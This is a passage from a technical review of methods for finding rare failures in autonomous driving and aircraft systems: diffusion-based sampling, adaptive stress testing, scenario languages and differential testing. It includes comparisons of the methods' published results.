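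The program can also sample without gradients, so it can use a black-box simulator. Without gradients, however, it took longer to reach a good design on most of the problems.

### DiFS

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues introduced Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS) in 2024. It needs no gradients from the simulator and doesn't assume that the distribution of failures has a simple shape. DiFS uses a diffusion model, which is a neural network trained on noisy versions of real samples to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. Here the samples are lists of disturbances, and the user can specify the robustness of the lists that the model generates.

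1. Draw lists from p, simulate them and train the diffusion model on the lists and their robustness.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the lists falls below, such as the lowest half.
3. Ask the model for new lists with robustness values spread between that threshold and failure, and simulate them.
4. Lower the threshold to match the new results, and retrain the model on every list so far that falls below it.
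5. Go back to step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The test problems had far longer lists than Bayesian optimisation usually handles. The last column shows the expected number of failures in the same number of random simulations.

| Problem | Numbers in the list | Failure probability | Training simulations | Failures expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 2 | 0.00036% | 50,000 | 0.2 |
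| Pendulum | 100 | 0.021% | 50,000 | 11 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 0.020% | 100,000 | 20 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 0.000056% | 100,000 | 0.06 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 0.011% | 100,000 | 11 |

The value given for the toy problem is the exact one because the published estimate is about ten times too high. The F-16 list is long because it contains the errors in six measurements at each of 200 time steps.

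After training, more than 66% of the lists that DiFS generated for the lander and the F-16 caused failures. Delecki and colleagues measured the variety of the generated failures against 1,000 true failures from long Monte Carlo runs. They drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other true failure. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods containing at least one generated failure. Density measures how many neighbourhoods the generated failures fall into, and is around 1 when they match the true failures well.

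On the toy problem, DiFS had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 1.00. It beat both baselines on both measures in all five problems. The baselines were adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to cause likely failures, and a cross-entropy method with two normal distributions. Both baselines had a coverage below 0.5 on the toy problem, the pendulum and the lander. The toy problem has two equally likely regions, so a method that finds only one of them can't reach a coverage much above 0.5.

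Coverage is useful for comparing methods in research, but a tester with a new system couldn't calculate it, because that takes a large set of true failures. Collecting them for the lander took two billion simulations and 520 days of sampling time.

DiFS also doesn't estimate how often failures occur. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) presents a newer method, DireSMC, which estimates the probability of failure by attaching weights to a diffusion model's samples. DireSMC was 9 to 1,413 times faster than Monte Carlo in tests that included a climate model, but this speedup has not yet been shown on a cyber-physical system.

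### An intersection and a commercial truck

DiFS learns failures for one starting situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the idea to any starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. They trained one model for each road the second car could arrive from, and compared this approach with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

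| Second car arrives from | Failure probability | Failure rate: diffusion / CEM | Coverage: diffusion / CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% / 0% | 0.80 / – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.78 / 0.38 |

The south results are by far the strongest. Monte Carlo needed 707 million simulations to find 1,028 failures there, while about one in five runs with the trained model failed. In the north, after 90 hours of training, the model's failure rate was only six times that of random sampling. It still had nearly twice the coverage of CEM, whose samples failed more often but covered fewer kinds of failure. The west score of 0.43 shows that a diffusion model can also miss more than half of the true neighbourhoods.

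In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied DiFS to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Monte Carlo sampling found no collisions in 2,000 simulations. After 1,000 training simulations each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 tests and DiFS in 3%.

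The errors behind the DiFS collisions were much more likely under the noise model. Warner and colleagues also describe these collisions as more diverse, but they give no diversity score, and nine collisions is a small sample. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so only five count as failures of the planner.

### DiffTilt

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, July 2026) applies diffusion models to the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. DiffTilt learns a joint model of the environment (the input signal x) and the execution (the trace y that the system produces in response). It works in two phases.

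Before the search, the program simulates 500 or 4,000 random inputs and trains a diffusion model p(x, y) on the pairs. It can reuse this model for every requirement on the same system. During the search, it simulates a few samples from the model and trains a second network, S, to give higher scores to pairs with lower robustness. It then samples from the tilted density

p(x, y) · e^(βS(x, y)) / Z,

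where β sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program uses the gradient of S to steer each step of the diffusion model. It picks one of the resulting candidates, simulates its input on the real system and retrains S. A wrong predicted trace therefore can't produce a false counterexample.

Tilting helps when failures tend to score higher than safe runs. If one sample in 1,000 from the original model is a failure, and e^(βS) is on average 1,000 times as large for failures as for safe runs, tilting raises the share of failures to about 50%. The tilted distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model of any distribution with at least the same average score.

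Khandait and colleagues argue that a joint model avoids having to find a rare input and then a rare response to it. But they show that in a deterministic simulator, where each input has only one response, the method reduces to importance sampling over inputs.

The table compares DiffTilt, using 4,000 training simulations, with FReaK, the strongest tool in the free format. It gives the number of successful runs out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those runs. The last three rows concern a truck with a trailer that drives for up to 500 seconds. The stated requirement is that the truck never reaches its parking position, so a "failure" is a run in which it parks successfully.

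| Requirement | FReaK | DiffTilt |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| AT51 | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| AT6a | 10 (7.4) | 9 (20.6) |
| CC4 | 10 (177) | 3 (25.3) |
| CC5 | 10 (48.2) | 9 (19.7) |
| CCx | 10 (111) | 10 (18.1) |
| Trailer, no obstacles, strict target | 1 (133) | 10 (30.9) |
| Trailer, random obstacles | 1 (110) | 10 (44.9) |
| Trailer, wide parking space | 10 (26.8) | 10 (56.3) |

DiffTilt did worse than FReaK on the transmission. The robustness is flat on AT51 and AT54, so S has no useful gradient there. DiffTilt did better on CCx, where FReaK has to check the requirement at many points in time. The low average on CC4 means little, because DiffTilt had at most 46 simulations per run and failed in seven of the ten runs.

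These counts leave out the 4,000 training simulations. FReaK needed only about 350 simulations on average to falsify all six chasing-cars requirements. If the training inputs resembled those that random search used in the competition, about four of the 4,000 would already have violated CCx. Training in advance therefore makes more sense when engineers have many requirements to test, or when violations are too rare to appear in the training data.

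The trailer results are stronger evidence that DiffTilt can handle long runs, but they don't isolate the effect of the search method, because DiffTilt used a detailed penalty for missing the target while FReaK could use only the STL requirement. With 500 training simulations, DiffTilt failed in every run on the first two trailer tasks in the table.

DiffTilt stops at its first counterexample, and its experiments did not measure variety. Its target distribution also differs from the failure distribution, because the original model reflects random test inputs rather than how people drive, and because the tilt is steep. With β = 100, the setting for the chasing cars, a pair that scores 0.1 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. If the search continued, it could concentrate on the deepest violations, much as an optimiser does.

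### Where the probabilities come from

The failure distribution is only as realistic as p(x). Dawson and Fan list the need to know p(x) as a notable limitation of their method. Engineers may be able to estimate it from recorded data, but Warner and colleagues note that real sensor errors are complicated, expensive to measure and specific to the hardware.

They solved this by using the largest errors that the safety specification allows. At 50 metres, for example, the error in the distance ahead has a standard deviation of 2 metres. They expect a truck with better sensors to be at least as safe as in these tests. But the failures then appear in proportion to their likelihood under the worst permitted sensor, which may differ from their likelihood on the road.

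The usual models also draw a new, independent error at every time step. With 100 steps, the chance that the average error exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction is less than 1 in 10^23. But a badly mounted sensor could produce such an error on every drive. A method that samples faithfully from these models would almost never return the failures that such a sensor causes.

Even a perfect model rarely generates rare failure modes. If failure mode B accounts for one failure in 1,000, then 1,000 independent draws miss it with a probability of 37%. Coverage may not reveal the gap, because a reference set of 1,000 true failures could also lack B. An engineer needs these proportions to estimate the risk in use, but a method that rewards new failure modes, such as an archive, would be better for finding an example of each.

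Training also takes many simulations. If each lasted an hour, the 100,000 that DiFS used for the F-16 would take over 11 years on one machine, compared with six weeks for a Bayesian search using 1,000. DiFS worked with 1,000 training simulations in the truck study, but only about 3% of its later tests were failures.

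## Generating longer and structurally different scenarios

Archives, distance penalties and sampling can make a set of failures more varied, but only among the inputs that the tester has encoded. A failure that needs a longer run, another vehicle or a new manoeuvre may require a different encoding. Testers can let a program choose each disturbance during the run, vary the objects in a scene, or generate scenarios from a written description. This freedom also makes it easier to cause crashes that no system could have avoided.

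### Choosing disturbances one step at a time

Adaptive stress testing treats a simulation as a series of decisions. At each time step, a learning program picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and the simulator moves forward by one step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as follows:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s
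- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

Every failure earns the same bonus, however severe, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward ranks failures by how likely they are. Suppose one failure needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs two with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.01. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first failure and −6.0 for the second, so the second earns a higher total reward, and it is 2.5 times as likely.

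Lee and colleagues optimised this reward with Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. The program tries other ways of continuing opening sequences that have led to high rewards, but it also favours branches it has rarely tried. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can't reuse an opening like this, because it has only one score for each run.

They tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search program couldn't access the software's internal state, so it couldn't save a simulation and continue it later. Instead, it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program could return to any earlier point by replaying them.

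Each encounter lasted up to 50 steps of one second. Three pilot commands at each step for each of two aircraft would make a fixed list of up to 300 numbers. Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting situations, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the situations. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft that had to climb was by then below the other one.

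Choosing disturbances one step at a time makes long lists of them manageable, but these runs were still short. DiffTilt handled trailer runs up to ten times as long. The step-by-step search also took 200,000 simulations, which would be impractical if each one took an hour.

### A reward for different failures

A search for the most likely failure is not designed to find several kinds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied such a search to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) extended this scenario to two cars and two pedestrians. The search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the sensor readings. With the usual reward, all 25 failures it returned were of one type, in which a pedestrian moved too close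 to a car that had already stopped.

Corso and colleagues then replaced the fixed reward for a failure with one that depends on how much its trajectory differs from those of the best failures found so far. To compare two trajectories, the program cuts each into the same number of pieces, finds the average position in each piece, and averages the distances between matching positions. If four pairs of positions are 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres apart, the difference is 2 metres. The reward is this difference, averaged over those best failures and multiplied by a weight γ.

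| Type of failure | Usual reward | Reward for different trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The entropy over the three types rises from 0 to 1.36 bits, out of a possible 1.58, with no increase in the number of search iterations. But the table covers only one set of 25 failures for each reward, and most of the failures are still of the original type. A larger γ also gives likelihood less weight, so the varied failures may be less likely to occur.

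Like dynamic time warping, this trajectory measure largely ignores speed, so two failures that differ mainly in timing would earn little reward.

### Varying the start as well as the behaviour

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing with the starting situation fixed during each search. *Dynasto*, from March 2026, varies both the starting situation and the behaviour of another vehicle, one after the other. Its system under test drives on a two-lane motorway with one other vehicle, in runs of up to 40 steps.

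In the first stage, a learning program controls the other vehicle. At each step, it can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It receives a large bonus for a collision that is valid under the rules. Both vehicles always start at 25 metres per second, with the other vehicle 32 to 80 metres ahead.

In the second stage, a genetic algorithm picks one of the recorded failures and changes the starting lanes, speeds, positions and headings. The simulator replays the other vehicle's recorded actions, while the car under test reacts to the new situation. The algorithm can therefore use only 11 numbers to vary a failure that needs a 40-step manoeuvre.

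With 4,000 simulations in total, the two stages together found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning program alone. They found about 50% more clusters of failures than the learning program alone, and about 20% more clusters than a version that developed the behaviour and the starting conditions at the same time. The clusters were based on the order of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, so a slightly different speed did not create a new cluster.

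The genetic algorithm contributed less to this variety. On one of the two driving systems, it found 31% more failures than random choice of starting conditions, but it did not find significantly more clusters on either. The gain in clusters therefore seems to come mainly from varying the starting conditions rather than from how they were chosen.

A list of 11 numbers is short enough for Bayesian optimisation, which *Dynasto* did not try. However, one of the numbers is only the label of a recorded failure, so a standard kernel would treat recordings 7 and 8 as similar even if they had nothing in common. The tester would need a kernel for categories or a separate search for each recording.

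### Scenes without a fixed list

Neither of these methods adds objects to the scene. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes a scene by collections of elements, such as the obstacles on a track. A collection can contain any number of elements, so the description has no fixed length.

Their program looks for a failure by changing scenes gradually. It begins with one random track, replaces some of its obstacles, simulates the new track and stores it as a branch of the old one. In 80% of steps, the full version continues from the track where the car came closest to a collision. In the other 20%, it generates a random track and continues from the stored track most similar to it, which moves the search towards unexplored layouts.

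This also saves simulation time. If the program moves an obstacle near the end of a track, the car drives as before until its sensor detects the change, so the program can keep the first part of the run and simulate only the rest. For example, if the sensor first detected the change nine minutes into a ten-minute drive, only the last minute would need a new simulation.

Elimelech and colleagues compared their method with three others by testing a neural network that steers a car along a winding track. The table gives averages over 20 searches. The car's controller runs once per simulated second, so the number of controller calls measures how much driving the program simulated.

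| Method | Tracks tested | Controller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Gradual changes without guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Gradual changes, full version | 89 | 4,524 |

The unguided version tested more tracks than Bayesian optimisation but simulated less driving, because it reused the beginnings of earlier runs. The full version also needed fewer tracks (89 rather than 123), but that difference could easily be due to chance. It is about one standard error if the counts vary as much as they normally do in random sampling.

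Elimelech and colleagues had to fix the number of obstacles at three to run Bayesian optimisation. They also replaced each obstacle's ordinary coordinates with its distance along the track and its closeness to the right-hand edge, because a winding track doesn't fit the rectangular ranges the method needs. They used the distance to a collision as the score and kept the software's default settings, so better tuning might have improved the results.

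A fixed list causes another problem when the objects are interchangeable. Swapping the first and second obstacles gives the same track but a different list. Three obstacles can be listed in six orders, and ten obstacles in about 3.6 million. A standard Gaussian process treats each order as a separate input, so a result for one order may barely improve its predictions for the others. An engineer could let the number of obstacles vary by adding an on/off switch for each, but the list would still include the positions of switched-off obstacles, which have no effect.

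The experiment did not test the benefit of the open-ended encoding, which lets the number of obstacles vary, because the new method also used exactly three throughout, although it could move them. The results are therefore evidence only for gradual changes and partial simulation.

### Scenario languages

An engineer may care about the type of situation but not the exact numbers. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a formal language for describing scenarios in this way. For example, an overtaking scenario might state that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another, moves into the lane to its left, passes, and ends up 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. The description doesn't specify the cars' speeds or exact paths.

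Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, present an open-source program that turns these descriptions into simulations:

1. Translate the description into a diagram of stages and the conditions for moving between them.
2. Use a logic solver to find a plan that meets the conditions on a simple grid, with cells one metre long and one lane wide.
3. Turn the plan into a series of waypoints for each vehicle.
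4. Let a motion planner drive the vehicles through the waypoints in a simulator.
5. Check the result against the original description, and reject it if it doesn't match.

They tried seven descriptions, such as following, overtaking and avoiding a parked car. In the basic version, the solver produced ten plans for each description. All 70 simulations matched their descriptions, but those made from the same description were very similar. The solver searches depth-first, so it usually makes a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. It used no surrogate or robustness score, so a search can return near-copies just because of the order in which it tries candidates.

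Bartocci and colleagues then drew values such as the starting distances at random before each call to the solver. Across 50 attempts per description, the simulations became much more varied, but some no longer matched their descriptions, and other attempts timed out. Timeouts were especially common in a version of overtaking that required a longer series of manoeuvres. Planning had already been the slowest step for that description in the basic version, so longer scenarios still take a lot of computing time even when the tester doesn't have to write a longer list.

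The study measured similarity by comparing the grid cells that vehicles occupied at any point in each simulation. If two simulations each cover 100 cells and share 80, they cover 120 different cells between them, and their similarity is 80/120 = 0.67. This measure doesn't account for when a vehicle was in each cell, so a near miss and a safe pass could have a similarity of 1.

RoadLogic doesn't search for failures, and its plans explicitly exclude collisions. A falsifier would have to replace one vehicle with the system under test and search over the values that RoadLogic draws at random. Bayesian optimisation could do this for one description at a time, as long as there were few of these values.

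Waypoints could also help Bayesian optimisation handle longer runs. Suppose a traffic simulator can drive each vehicle to any destination. With two numbers per destination, a scene with four vehicles needs eight numbers, whether it lasts one minute or ten. The simulator would fill in the lane changes and braking on the way. The search could then find only failures that involve driving the simulator can produce, so an overly cautious traffic model might never cause a dangerous cut-in.

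### Accident reports as a source of new situations

Someone still has to write the descriptions in a scenario language. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes them from 20 official reports of accidents in the United States, turning each report into a logical scenario before the search begins. It uses a language model to write the encoding, unlike LLM-Falsifier, which uses one to choose numbers within a fixed encoding.

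GPT-4 first reduces a report to the vehicles' initial actions and a sequence of interactions, such as one vehicle changing lanes and another braking. A second prompt turns this sequence into a test template with ranges for speeds and positions. Fixed rules replace unsuitable ranges, such as those that would let two cars overlap at the start. The program then removes the recorded actions of the vehicle that did least to cause the accident and has the Baidu Apollo driving software control it.

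A genetic algorithm searches each logical scenario for collisions, using closeness, interaction between vehicles and variety as its objectives. Tang and colleagues compared it with random testing and AV-Fuzzer, running 1,400 simulations for each method. They sorted the collisions into types by what the vehicles did beforehand.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Simulations until the last new type |
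|---|---|---|---|
| LeGEND | 96 | 11 | 1,354 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 297 | 4 | 594 |
| Random testing | 64 | 2 | 642 |
| LeGEND with a single prompt | 28 | 2 | 982 |

LeGEND found about a third as many collisions as AV-Fuzzer but nearly three times as many types. AV-Fuzzer had found all of its types before the halfway point, but LeGEND was still finding new ones close to the end, so it would probably have found more with a larger budget.

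This is good evidence that the encoding can limit variety, but it isn't a fair test of the two search algorithms. Tang and colleagues kept AV-Fuzzer to a fixed road with a constant number of other vehicles, because it has little ability to vary either. LeGEND's reports included straight and curved roads and different numbers of vehicles, so some of its 11 types may have been impossible in the scenes AV-Fuzzer could search.

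Wider input alone was not enough, however. The single-prompt version used the same reports but found only two types. Some of its logical scenarios left out manoeuvres that had led to the accident, while others had the wrong order of events or unsuitable ranges. A language model can therefore reduce variety if it translates the reports badly.

Ten graduate students checked a sample of LeGEND's translations and mostly agreed that they were accurate, but noticed that the model sometimes invented actions when a report gave none. The reports describe human drivers' accidents from 2005 to 2007, so a search based on them may miss situations that people handle easily but automated driving software doesn't.

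### Failures that no system could avoid

A search that controls other road users can usually force a crash, for example by making a car swerve into the opposite lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing discourages this by preferring likely disturbances, but their likelihood depends on the model of the environment. In the aircraft tests, the simulated pilots kept flying as they had intended for five seconds after the first instruction. The search found near collisions in which the pilot happened to manoeuvre in the opposite direction during that delay, which real pilots don't normally do.

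A tester can instead count only failures that are the system's fault. Corso and colleagues tried this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and proper reactions. They counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules in more than a chosen share of time steps. With the usual reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. The car broke the rules at some point in every collision found with the new reward, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run.

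One of these collisions happened because sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked in front of it. An engineer can learn more from this than from a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. But Corso and colleagues tested the blame rule and the reward for different trajectories separately, and left combining them for later work, so their 25 varied failures could still include many that the car couldn't avoid.

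*Dynasto* uses a safe distance to decide whether a collision is valid. If the car under test is following the other vehicle in the same lane, the distance in metres is

(v² − u²) / 10 + 0.2v + 5,

where v is the speed of the car under test and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in metres per second. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the car reacts in 0.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second each, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the car is travelling at 29 and the other vehicle at 20, it is about 55 metres. A collision after the other vehicle cuts in at a shorter distance is invalid, and the program discards it.

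Such rules can also discard real faults. One of *Dynasto*'s rules rejects a collision if the other vehicle sped up behind the car in the same lane, and the published formula applies to the whole run. If the other vehicle speeds up behind the car, overtakes safely, and is then hit when the car changes lanes carelessly, the rule would reject the collision because of the earlier acceleration, even though the car was at fault.

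Another way to exclude unavoidable failures is to run a second system in the same situation. Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace. The method gives both simulations the same random seeds and assigns a reward when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. Such a failure shows a relative weakness in the new system. The comparison can't reveal faults that make both systems fail, which may be just as dangerous.

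In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) use a planner as the second system. Their tool, AIProbe, first generates varied environments and tasks with Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 100 samples, this method divides each parameter's range into 100 equal intervals and takes one value from each. The samples cover each parameter's range evenly, but not every combination of values.

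For each task, the planner looks for a safe sequence of actions, using the same actions as the system under test but none of its decision-making software. In one test domain, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. If lava blocks every route, the task is impossible and the agent isn't at fault. If the planner finds a safe route but the agent steps on lava, the agent has made an error. Mehta and colleagues report that in five domains, AIProbe found more errors than existing methods, and a larger number of distinct errors.

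AIProbe's planner searches only to a limited depth, so it can miss a safe plan. AIProbe would then attribute the failure to the environment even though the system could have avoided it. This is more likely in long or complicated tasks, where a safe plan needs more steps. A tester who makes scenarios longer to find new failures therefore needs a stronger planner to tell which failures the system could have avoided.
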